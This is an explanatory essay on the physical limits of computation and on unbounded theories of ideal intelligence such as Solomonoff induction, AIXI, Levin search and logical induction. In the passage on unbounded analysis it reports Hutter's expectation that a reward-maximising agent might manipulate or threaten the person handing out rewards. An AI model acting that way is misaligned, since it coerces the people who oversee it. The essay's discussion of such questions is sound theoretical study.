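The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, or 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year. A machine at room temperature that used a year of that energy and erased only one bit for each string it tested could test about 4 × 10⁵⁴ strings. That covers every string of 181 bits, or 22 characters. Cooling the machine to three degrees above absolute zero would allow a hundred times as many tests, enough for only one more character.

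A computer can avoid releasing most of this heat by not erasing anything. Swapping 0 and 1, for example, loses no information and in principle releases no heat. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) explains that John von Neumann was wrong when he guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation had to release this much heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps. It can keep its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run backwards to return its memory to its starting state.

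*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) reports that early general methods for making computation reversible either squared the memory needed or made the running time exponentially longer. But Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, maintains that the overhead need not be large. Correcting errors means erasing them, so Lloyd expects any real computer to give off some heat.

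Some critics reject Landauer's principle altogether. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) lists several objections, including the claim that a machine could erase information without releasing heat. Bennett responds to one proposed design, in which a program splits into two branches that later return to a single starting instruction. The program never explicitly erases a bit, but it releases heat when the branches rejoin because two states become one. A 2012 experiment also supported the principle.

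### Why energy limits speed

Reversible computers still face a speed limit. In the 1960s Hans-Joachim Bremermann used the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics to argue that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Critics objected that he had misinterpreted the principle, but Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later proved a similar limit on firmer grounds. A system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change into a state reliably distinguishable from the old one, where ħ is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so more energy allows faster flips.

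Lloyd applied this to a computer that weighs one kilogram:

1. By Einstein's formula E = mc², the computer has about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy.
2. With all that energy in a single logic gate, one operation takes at least π × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ ÷ (2 × 9 × 10¹⁶) seconds, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵¹ seconds.
3. The computer can therefore do at most about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Dividing the energy among many gates doesn't raise the total rate of computation, because each gate then runs more slowly. The limit also applies to a reversible computer, because the energy has to be present even if it isn't used up.

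In a year this machine could test every string of 24 characters, only two more than the machine that used the Sun's energy. Nobody knows how to build it. All its matter would have to become energy, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations, removing the errors would release about as much heat as the Sun does. He estimates that a kilogram of matter that stayed as ordinary atoms could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

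### Memory and the speed of light

A system that can be in N distinguishable states can store log₂ N bits. A limited amount of energy in a limited space allows only a finite number of states, so memory is finite too. Lloyd's figure for one kilogram in one litre is about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Jacob Bekenstein's work on black holes led to a more general limit, which Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* puts at 1.4 × 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre of a region's surface.

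An exhaustive search needs little memory, because the machine can reuse the same space for each string. Memory matters more when the answer is long.

The speed of light causes delays in large machines. Light needs about 40 milliseconds to cross a machine the size of the Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres across. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, note that Nvidia's H100 chip runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second and that light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle. The chip would complete nearly 80 million cycles while a signal crossed the Earth-sized machine. One part of the machine could still answer an easy question quickly, but any step that needs a result from the far side would have to wait. For a machine as wide as the Earth's orbit, the wait would be over 16 minutes.

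This delay also limits how much extra processors can help. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) describes a 1988 result by David Fisher. It assumes that processors fill space in every direction and that each takes one step per round, where a round is the time a signal needs to reach a neighbouring processor. After t rounds, only processors within a distance of about t can have affected the answer. Their number grows like t³, and each has taken at most t steps, so the number of useful steps grows no faster than t⁴. A job of T steps therefore needs at least about the fourth root of T rounds, however many processors there are. If the processors are a centimetre wide, testing 2⁴⁰⁰ strings would take them over a trillion years.

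### Everything in the observable universe

In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd extended the calculation to all the matter whose light could have reached us since the Big Bang. He multiplied the density of matter by the volume of this region, used E = mc² to find the energy, and converted the energy into operations per second. Multiplying this rate by the age of the universe gave about 10¹²⁰ operations so far. The same matter could store about 10⁹⁰ bits, or perhaps 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too, so a proof with a googolplex symbols would not fit.

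There are about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ strings of 400 bits, so by Lloyd's estimate, testing all of them would take more operations than the observable universe could have performed. The estimate is rough and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but adding one 8-bit character multiplies the number of strings by 256. Goldbach's conjecture, written as "Every even number above two is a sum of two primes", takes 50 characters, or 400 bits, so an exhaustive search on this scale would barely reach the statement of the conjecture, let alone a proof.

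For comparison, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's model Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Training newer models has probably taken more.

| Machine | Operations | Longest strings it could test in full |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's training run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 11 characters |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, for a year | 3 × 10⁴⁷ | 19 characters |
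| The Sun's energy for a year, erasing one bit per string | 4 × 10⁵⁴ | 22 characters |
| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit, for a year | 2 × 10⁵⁸ | 24 characters |
| The observable universe so far | 10¹²⁰ | almost 50 characters |

The first row counts arithmetic operations, each of which involves many operations on single bits, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. Counting bit operations instead would add only a few characters.

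### What quantum computers change

The popular idea that a quantum computer tries every answer at once is misleading, because measuring its quantum bits reveals only one string of bits. Describing n quantum bits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, one for each possible string. The probability of measuring a given string is the square of its amplitude's size, so if all the amplitudes are equal, the result is no better than a random guess.

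In 1996, Lov Grover found a faster quantum algorithm for finding the one right string among N. Each string's amplitude starts at 1/√N, and each round of the algorithm raises the right string's amplitude by about 2/√N at first. After roughly 0.8 × √N rounds, a measurement will almost certainly give the right string, whereas an ordinary search needs about N/2 tries on average. Strings of 100 bits take only about 2⁵⁰ rounds, so Grover's algorithm can search strings twice as long as an ordinary search can in the same number of steps.

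No quantum algorithm can do much better than Grover's if it can get information only by testing strings. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved this in 1994, before Grover had found his algorithm. They compared a search in which no string is right with one in which the only right string is the one given the least weight in the first search's tests. They showed that the algorithm needs about √N tests to distinguish the two cases.

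Problems with more structure can allow a bigger speed-up. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time by using patterns in arithmetic. Aaronson stresses that nobody knows of a similar algorithm for NP-complete problems, and that most researchers don't expect one. For 3-SAT, Grover's search through every combination takes about 1.414ⁿ steps, which is slower than the ordinary algorithm that takes 1.307ⁿ. Combining the two methods takes about 1.143ⁿ steps, which is still exponential.

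Grover's algorithm gives less of an advantage when a search is split among machines. If M quantum computers share a search of N strings, each has N/M strings to cover and needs about √(N/M) rounds, so the search is only √M times faster than with one. The larger machines in the table would have to do most of their work in parallel and would lose much of Grover's advantage, so doubling the lengths in the table would overstate what they could search.

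### Time travel and infinitely fast computers

Some proposals rely on a physical process to do the search. One old idea is that soap film between two glass plates forms the shortest network connecting a set of pegs. Finding that network is an NP-hard problem. When Aaronson tried it, the film usually formed the shortest network with three or four pegs, but with more pegs it often settled into a longer one.

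A computer that could use time travel would be more powerful. Einstein's equations have solutions that contain closed timelike curves, paths that lead back into their own past. In 1991 David Deutsch proposed that events around such a loop must be consistent. A program could then search a list of possible solutions by receiving one of them from its own future. If the string it receives is a valid solution, the program sends the same string back. Otherwise it sends back the next string on the list. If a solution exists, only a valid one is consistent, so the program would receive a valid one. Aaronson and John Watrous later showed that computers of this kind could efficiently solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These include every problem in NP, but not the halting problem. Nobody knows whether closed timelike curves can exist,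 and a quantum theory of gravity may rule them out.

Hypercomputers are hypothetical machines that would solve the halting problem. One version takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. After two seconds it has taken infinitely many steps, enough to determine whether any given program ever stops. But after fewer than 150 steps, each further step would have to be shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Most physicists think that shorter times have no meaning. Other versions rely on unusually curved spacetimes that let an observer see a computer's entire infinite run, and Aaronson thinks that the Planck scale rules these out too.

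Physicists don't yet have a complete quantum theory of gravity, so these arguments are weaker than a proof. Aaronson (2019) warns in *NP-complete Problems and Physics* that it is easy to project "wildest computational hopes" onto a theory that doesn't exist yet.

### Are the limits too loose to matter?

Markov considers limits like Lloyd's "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers". By his account, chips could improve steadily for 150 years before reaching Lloyd's limit, but in 2014 the industry expected only another 10 to 20 years of such improvement. Engineers run into other problems much sooner. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a modern logic gate gives off between a thousand and a million times Landauer's minimum each time it switches. Much of a chip's energy also goes into sending signals along wires. Ho and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that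 conventional chips could become only about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023.

Markov is right about practical computers, since planning a data centre doesn't require knowing how much a kilogram of plasma could calculate. The limits also allow large inputs for problems with polynomial algorithms. For example, an algorithm that takes n³ steps could process an input of size 10⁴⁰ in 10¹²⁰ operations.

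When the computation required grows exponentially, though, even a large error in the limit hardly changes the conclusion. A 200-fold gain in efficiency extends an exhaustive search by less than one character. If Lloyd's figure for the universe were too low by a factor of a trillion, the search could reach only five more characters.

Most problems have methods that avoid exhaustive search, so the table does not show which theorems a machine could prove. For a few problems, though, mathematicians have proved that every method is slow. One example, mentioned by Aaronson, is Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer's result about a simple logical language for whole numbers and finite sets of them. They proved that any circuit of ordinary logic gates that can determine whether each sentence of up to 610 characters is true needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates. A machine could reuse its gates, but it would still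 need about 100,000 times as many operations as Lloyd estimates the universe has performed so far. No ordinary computer within Lloyd's limits could therefore handle all of these sentences, although some are easy.

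## Why do formal theories of ideal intelligence assume unlimited computation?

The best-known mathematical theories of ideal intelligence define what a reasoner should conclude or do, but set no limit on its speed or memory. Solomonoff induction is a theory of ideal prediction, and AIXI extends it to action. AIXI would come close to the popular idea of a mind that answers instantly, since it could name the factors of any number as soon as it understood the question. The people who proposed these theories knew that nobody could build such an agent. They left out computation so that they could first define what an intelligent machine should be trying to do.

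### Weighing every program

Bayesian updating is the standard mathematical rule for learning from evidence. We start with a list of hypotheses and give each one a probability, called its prior. When evidence arrives, we multiply each hypothesis's probability by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and we think the two equally likely. After one toss lands heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed is 2/3. After ten heads in a row, it is 1,024/1,025.

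The rule doesn't specify which hypotheses to list or what priors to give them. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff answered both questions using a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. His list contains every program for that machine, and a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is also the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) traces the inclusion of every program to Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the facts, and the weights to Ockham, who advised preferring simple ones.

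Here is a toy version with four programs, each of which prints an endless sequence of bits:

| Program | Length | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 11111111… | 1/4 |
| B | 3 bits | 10101010… | 1/8 |
| C | 4 bits | 11011011… | 1/16 |
| D | 5 bits | 11101110… | 1/32 |

Suppose the first bit is 1, which fits all four programs. A, C and D print another 1 next, and together they have 11/15 of the total weight, so the probability of a second 1 is about 73 per cent. A second 1 would rule out B. Of the remaining programs, A and D predict a third 1 and C predicts a 0, so the probability of a third 1 is 9/11, or about 82 per cent. If the third bit is 0, only C remains, and it predicts a 1 next. In the full theory, infinitely many longer programs whose output also begins with 110 would remain too.

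Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this method learns any pattern whose probabilities a program can compute. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), the squared errors in the predicted probabilities should add up to at most about 0.35 for each bit in the shortest program that computes the true probabilities, plus a constant. If that program has 1,000 bits, the total should be at most about 350 plus the constant, even over an infinite sequence, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

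### From prediction to action

AIXI adds actions and rewards. In each cycle the agent takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. The reward is a number, such as 1 for winning a game of chess and 0 at all other times. If the agent's life lasts m cycles, Hutter's equation for its action in cycle k is:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^−ℓ(q)

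The brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over. The equation is easiest to read from right to left:

- 2^−ℓ(q) is Solomonoff's weight for a program q, which here stands for a possible environment.
- U is the universal Turing machine. The sum in front of the weight includes only the programs that would respond to actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. Since these include everything that has already happened, any program that gets the past wrong drops out.
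- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now until the end.
- Σ(oₘrₘ) adds up the results for everything the agent might perceive in the last cycle, which amounts to taking an average.
- max(aₘ) picks the last action with the best average. The maximums and sums alternate because the agent will see the result of each action before it has to choose the next.
- arg max(aₖ) returns the best action for the present cycle.

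For example, an agent might have two buttons and three turns. The left button always gives a reward of 1. The right button always gives 0 according to a 3-bit program, and always gives 2 according to a 4-bit program. The shorter program has twice the weight, so its probability is 2/3. With only one turn, the right button would be worth 2/3 on average, so the agent should press left. With three turns, pressing left each time yields 3. Pressing right first yields 6 if the longer program is true, and 2 if the shorter one is, because the agent then switches to the left button. The average is 3⅓, so AIXI presses right first, experimenting without being told to.

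In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same idea to score any agent's intelligence, which they described as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The score is the sum of the agent's expected rewards across all environments, with each reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplied by 2 to the minus K, where K is the length of the shortest program for that environment. We can apply this to the two-button example by dividing the rewards by 6, the most anyone could earn. An agent that always presses left then scores about 0.094, and one that tries the right button first scores about 0.104. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximises the same weighted sum.

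### Why unlimited time is still not enough

Bayesian updating is an ordinary calculation if the list of hypotheses is finite and we can compute what each one predicts. Solomonoff's list is infinite and, worse, includes programs that never print their next bit. Because of the halting problem, no algorithm can always distinguish these from programs that are just very slow. If we add each program's weight as soon as its output matches the evidence, the total rises towards the right value, but we never know how far it still has to go. Legg and Hutter's score has the same problem, because showing that a program is the shortest for its output means showing that no shorter program will ever produce it.

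Computer scientists call a quantity limit computable if a program can print a series of guesses that eventually get as close as we like to the right answer, even though we may never know when they are close. Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable. Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI's actions were too, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the usual definition for an agent with an unlimited lifetime is not limit computable, at least for some choices of the universal machine. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and then better estimates of their values will never show which to choose, or that it doesn't matter. The other reason is that the usual definition only counts futures in which the environment keeps responding forever.

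Leike and Hutter also showed how to avoid both problems. The agent becomes limit computable if we calculate future rewards differently and accept an action whose value is within some small margin of the best. The original AIXI would need more than the halting device described earlier, so "unlimited computation" in this theory can mean more than a computer with endless time and memory.

### Would AIXI know all of mathematics?

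The theorems about AIXI roughly cover environments that a program could generate. Suppose an environment gives AIXI a number and rewards it for naming two smaller numbers whose product is that number. A short program can generate this environment, and once AIXI has learned the rule, it will answer correctly every time, however large the number. Hutter's example is breaking RSA, an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring. He explains that this is easy for AIXI because the theory counts only how many cycles an agent needs to learn something, not how long it spends computing.

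The same would be true of an environment that displayed mathematical statements and rewarded proofs that Lean accepted. If a statement had a proof short enough to submit as an action, AIXI would submit one as soon as it had learned the task. This is very close to the popular idea of a machine that solves mathematics instantly. AIXI can do it because its definition ignores computation time, and the environment doesn't change while AIXI computes its next action.

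But an environment could reward AIXI for correctly answering whether Antihydra, a six-state Turing machine whose halting is unsettled, ever stops. A program that rewards "yes" and a program that rewards "no" are about equally long, and both fit everything AIXI has observed, so it may have to guess and learn from the reward. AIXI has no store of mathematical truths to consult, and Hutter stresses that logic and deduction are not part of its design. He hopes that it would learn to reason logically if that helped it earn rewards.

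Solomonoff's method would do no better than tossing a coin in an environment that always outputs the bit to which the method assigns a lower probability. This doesn't contradict Solomonoff's theorem, because such an environment would have to be incomputable itself.

### Knowing everything that follows

These theories assume what philosophers call logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Such a reasoner would already know the factors of every number if it knew the rules of arithmetic, and whether White can force a win if it knew the rules of chess.

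Formal theories of ideal intelligence assume unlimited computation because ordinary probability theory requires it. If one statement follows from another, it must be at least as probable. Someone who is certain of the rules of arithmetic must therefore also be certain that 1,591 = 43 × 37. If you think 1,591 is as likely to be prime as not, your probabilities break the rules of the theory, although few people would call you irrational for not having done the calculation.

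The same problem affects epistemic logic, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In this logic, you know a statement if it is true in every possible world that fits your information. There is no possible world in which 1,591 is prime, so the logic implies that everybody knows it isn't. Hintikka recognised the problem and later suggested allowing "impossible" worlds, where some false mathematical statements are true. We would still have to decide which of those worlds a person can rule out without doing the calculation.

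Aaronson uses the same number in his essay on complexity and philosophy, in an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. If asked whether 43 × 37 is 1,591, you can work it out as (40 + 3)(40 − 3), or 1,600 − 9. If asked for the prime factors of 1,591, you will probably need much longer. Both answers express the same fact, so whether you "know" it seems to depend on how someone asks.

Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a reasonably fast method for answering a whole family of questions. You know how to multiply numbers quickly, but not how to factor them quickly. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed basic operations that are quick to perform, such as addition and multiplication, along with rules for combining them. Everything we can build from his list takes polynomial time, so we can assume that a reasoner can do all of it without assuming that it has unlimited computing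 power.

Aaronson points out that this leaves several puzzles. Telling whether a large number is prime is hard in general, but anyone can see that 432,150 is not, because it ends in 0. So what we know depends on which family of questions we think a question belongs to. Another puzzle is that perfect play in 8-by-8 chess might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, yet this technically counts as polynomial because the board never grows. Aaronson thinks complexity theory is still far from a full account of knowledge without omniscience.

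Alan Turing had already warned that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume a mind sees all the consequences of a fact at once. He called this "a very useful assumption under many circumstances", but said people too easily forget that it is false.

### Why make an assumption that is false?

Hutter's first reason is that it helps to define the goal before looking for a method. If we assume unlimited computing power, he writes, playing perfect chess and solving NP-complete problems become trivial, but driving a car or surviving in nature do not. The difference is that we can define winning at chess exactly, but not coping with an unfamiliar world. "The AI problem has not yet been well defined," he wrote in 2003, and he offered AIXI as a definition.

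An ideal can also serve as an upper limit. If AIXI cannot do something even with unlimited computation, a practical machine should not rely on doing it. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, with no evidence about which leads to the highest reward forever and which leads to none. AIXI can only guess, and thinking faster would not help. No agent can learn to do well in every environment of this kind, because it gets evidence only after its choice is final.

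A third reason is that assuming unlimited computation makes it easier to see the problems that more computing power would not solve. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein made a similar argument in a 2014 research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies how to make advanced AI safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, calls this approach unbounded analysis. He thinks that if we can't say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, we don't yet understand what the problem is. Hutter's questions about AIXI include a problem that a faster computer would not remove. He expects that an agent built only to maximise its reward might manipulate or threaten the person who hands out the rewards.

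Supporters of unbounded analysis often cite the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must contain a hidden person, because he thought no machine could choose moves in such an open-ended game. There was a person inside, but Poe was wrong about what machines could do. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly if it could follow every possible line of play to the end. He estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ lines, roughly the number of operations that Lloyd thinks the observable universe could have performed so far. Shannon then turned this impossible method into a practical one, in which the computer would look only a few moves ahead and estimate how good the resulting positions were. IBM's Deep Blue used a much more refined version of this approach when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

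Chess is a favourable example, though, because people knew its rules and goal exactly. Even so, the practical method took 47 years to produce a program that could beat the champion. Researchers developed other successful methods by starting with something that worked on a small scale, and explained them later or not at all. Shannon's example shows that an ideal that assumes unlimited computation can be useful, but not that researchers should usually start with one.

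### How good is the ideal?

AIXI depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The choice makes little difference for prediction, since switching machines changes the number of errors by at most a constant. This is because each machine can run the other's programs through a fixed-length translator. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI has no such guarantee.

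Leike and Hutter start with any behaviour that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing. They then imagine an environment that matches the ordinary one as long as the agent does nothing, but never gives reward again once the agent does anything else, a state they call "hell". They can choose a universal machine that makes the program for this environment very short, so AIXI gives the environment a large weight. Suppose that weight is 100 times the weight of all the ordinary possibilities together. If AIXI acts, it can expect at most about 1/101 of the maximum reward, so it will keep doing nothing if that earns more than 1/100 of the maximum. It will never find out that acting would not have led to hell, because the two environments look the same until it acts.

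The same trick can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. Suppose AIXI gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the threat forces it to follow a rule that predicts only every third bit correctly. AIXI will follow the rule, even though tossing a coin would make it right half the time.

These examples also undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, can get almost the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure if the universal machine is chosen to suit it. Another supposed advantage of AIXI was that no other agent could do at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that the same is true of every agent, because some environment always rewards its choices.

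One reply is that the machines in these examples are unnatural, since their designers gave short programs to bizarre environments. But nobody has found a good definition of a natural machine. We could require that a short program translate between a natural machine and some standard one, but then we would have to justify the standard machine. Another reply is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed a version that eventually performs well on average in every computable environment, whichever universal machine we use. However, it has to try actions that it expects to be disastrous, and it can satisfy the definition of eventual success by walking into a trap in which no later action matters. Leike and Hutter still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard, but only relative to the choice of machine. Hutter, who invented AIXI, co-wrote both papers and has therefore accepted some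 of the strongest objections to his early claims.

Bill Hibbard makes the more practical objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that agents that start with considerable knowledge about the Earth do better on it than AIXI would. He adds that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI. Hutter largely agrees. He compares AIXI to a newborn with a powerful brain and almost no knowledge, and expects that a robot with such a brain would run out of battery without a teacher. The objection matters less if AIXI sees a lot of data about our world before it has to act.

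Another problem is that AIXI's definition treats the agent and the environment as two separate machines, neither of which can read or write the other's memory. A real computer is part of the world it thinks about. Someone can switch it off or change its code, and it may need to reason about its own future decisions. AIXI is incomputable, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. Soares and Fallenstein saw this as one of the problems that unlimited computation does not solve.

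The most important objection for mathematics is that AIXI ignores how long a search takes. With unlimited computation, factoring a number is as easy as multiplying, and finding a proof is as easy as checking one. AIXI can therefore help to define a good answer, but we can't use it to work out how long any machine would need to find one.

### Attempts to make the ideal computable

In 1973, Leonid Levin published a method that works for any problem whose solutions we can recognise. It runs every possible program side by side and checks each answer. A program ℓ bits long gets a fraction 2^−ℓ of the computer's time. If the best program is ℓ bits long and needs t steps, including the time to check its answer, the total time is at most 2^ℓ · t, according to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017).

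The factor 2^ℓ does not depend on the size of the problem. So if some polynomial-time program finds satisfying values for every satisfiable 3-SAT formula, Levin search also finds them in polynomial time. We may therefore already have written down a polynomial-time method for these problems without being able to prove that it runs in polynomial time.

Levin search would still be useless in practice. If the best program has only 10 bits, Levin search may take about a thousand times as long as that program. Few useful programs are as short as 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, but even at that length the factor is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A job that took the best program a microsecond could then take Levin search more than 10²⁸⁷ years.

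Hutter's 2002 paper *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a method that avoids multiplying the running time by such a huge factor. The method starts with any program that solves a problem, however slowly. While that program runs, the method searches for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers within a certain time limit. Whenever it finds a faster program, it switches to that one. For large enough inputs, the total time is at most about five times the shortest time limit that can be proved, provided that the time limits are quick to calculate.

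An input may have to be enormous to count as "large enough." Chedid's summary of the result includes a fixed delay of about 40 · 2^(n+1) · n² steps for a proof that is n bits long, plus a further constant. For a 1,000-bit proof, that is about 10³⁰⁹ steps, and a proof that a complicated program is correct and fast would usually be much longer. Hutter's method also replaces the problem of finding a fast program with the problem of finding a proof, which it attempts by exhaustive search. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program, because every program that solves them can be replaced by a much faster one.

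Hutter's computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, uses a similar idea. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps to choose an action:

1. Before it acts, AIXItl checks every string of bits up to a chosen length to see whether it is a proof that some program never overestimates the reward it will earn.
2. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are at most l bits long.
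3. In each cycle it runs all of them for up to t steps. Each one proposes an action and states how much reward it expects.
4. AIXItl takes the action with the highest stated reward.

The proofs in the first step prevent a bad program from being chosen because it overrates itself. Hutter showed that AIXItl is at least as good, by this standard, as any program within the limits whose choices can be justified in this way. But it needs about t · 2^l steps in each cycle, after an even longer search for proofs. For programs of one megabyte, or eight million bits, 2^l has about 2.4 million digits. AIXItl could also miss an excellent program that cannot be proved reliable.

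If some program of length l can outperform people, then so can AIXItl, but it may need 2^l times as long for each action. Hutter called this constant factor "unfortunately very large". Because the time grows so quickly with l, AIXItl is not a realistic way to build a general intelligence, and we can infer little from its existence about when anyone will build one.

Researchers have had more success with looser approximations of AIXI. Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, built an agent called MC-AIXI-CTW, which considers only a limited family of patterns in recent events and a random sample of possible futures. According to Hutter's 2012 article, it learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. This is some evidence that AIXI can guide practical work, although the agent lacks AIXI's guarantees for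 every computable environment.

### General relativity from three frames

People can easily slip from describing the ideal to making claims about a machine. In his 2008 essay "That Alien Message", Yudkowsky wrote that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely.

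Solomonoff's ideal reasoner would meet this standard without seeing any frames, because its list contains every program, including one that simulates general relativity. But three frames would do little to move that program up the list. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for an apple falling one metre near the Earth's surface differ by less than a billionth of a metre, far too little for a webcam to detect. The shortest programs that fit three frames would probably not contain a theory of gravity, and might just move a red patch down the picture a little faster each time.

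A real machine doesn't start with a list of every program, so it would have to find general relativity. If it searched as Levin's method does, finding a program of ℓ bits could take about 2^ℓ times as long as running it. A cleverer machine could do much better, as Einstein did, but Einstein had centuries of physics to build on. Yudkowsky's claim needs an argument that a machine could find the theory with a feasible amount of computation, and the ideal can't provide one because it assumes unlimited computation.

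In 2023, a pseudonymous computational physicist replied to Yudkowsky that three frames don't contain enough information to work out either theory, and that an AI with internet access could look both theories up. He added that knowing the laws of physics is very different from being able to calculate what follows from them. To describe the 28 electrons in one unit of table salt exactly, using only ten points in each direction of space, a computer would have to store about 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

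Physicists still get useful answers about salt by using approximations that need far less computation. The physicist doubted that an AI could always find approximations as accurate as it needed, but he had no proof that better ones don't exist, and he thought quantum computers might help. His point about missing information holds even with unlimited computing power. Suppose an AI chats with one of its developers for a week and then has one chance to guess his password, which is the name of his first cat. If a stranger named the cat before his family adopted it, the conversation will contain almost no information about the name, and the AI could do little better than guess a common cat name.

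## What does ideal reasoning become when computation is limited?

Suppose someone asks how likely it is that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7. The known methods for finding the nth digit take at least about n steps, so even a one-kilogram computer running at Lloyd's limit would need around 10⁴¹ years. A sensible person would answer "about one in ten", since there are ten possible digits and no reason to favour any of them, but the standard rules of probability don't allow that answer.

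In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) trace the problem to logical omniscience. The rules of arithmetic imply either "the digit is a 7" or its negation, so anyone certain of those rules must give the claim a probability of 1 or 0, and would have to compute the digit to know which.

The usual defence of the rules is that anyone who breaks them can be led into bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose you will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. Someone who has computed the digit can profit either way, by buying the ticket from you if the digit is a 7 and selling it to you if it isn't. But this only shows that they know mathematics that you don't. By this standard, everyone who hasn't worked out all of mathematics is irrational. Ian Hacking's 1967 paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability* opens with a remark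 on this difficulty by Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the standard theory. Savage noted that to comply fully with the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

### Early answers

The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that real people and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate, and proposed the study of "bounded rationality". Much of his work concerned satisficing, or searching until you find an option that meets a standard you set beforehand. Suppose you are selling a house, each week brings one offer that is equally likely to be anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, and each week of waiting costs you $2,000. The best rule is to accept the first offer of at least $280,000. On average you will wait five weeks and get $290,000, which leaves $280,000 after the cost of waiting. If you hold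 out for at least $290,000, on average you will wait ten weeks and end up with $275,000.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian accept that satisficing describes many real decisions well, but object that it didn't lead to a general account of how a limited reasoner should work. Even when we can calculate the best standard for a satisficer to use, a different kind of program might do better.

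I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of the ultraintelligent machine, suggested in 1971 that a reasoner should maximise "expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". He called this Type II rationality. He also wrote about "dynamic" probabilities, which change as a person thinks. For example, about 13 per cent of the numbers between 2,000 and 3,000 are prime, so you might start by giving 2,491 that chance of being prime. You then notice that it isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. About 55 per cent of the numbers in this range that pass that test are prime, so you raise your estimate to 55 per cent. Then you try 47, find that 47 × 53 = 2,491, and lower it to 0. Your estimate changed through calculation alone, without any new information about the outside world. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that such probabilities cannot obey the standard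 axioms, because obeying them also takes computation.

Hacking proposed relaxing the axioms so that you only have to respect a logical connection once you know about it. Until you compute the digit of π, you may therefore give "it is a 7" a probability of one in ten. But you may also give it nine in ten, because Hacking's rule doesn't determine which probability to choose. Garrabrant and colleagues criticize later proposals of this kind for the same reason.

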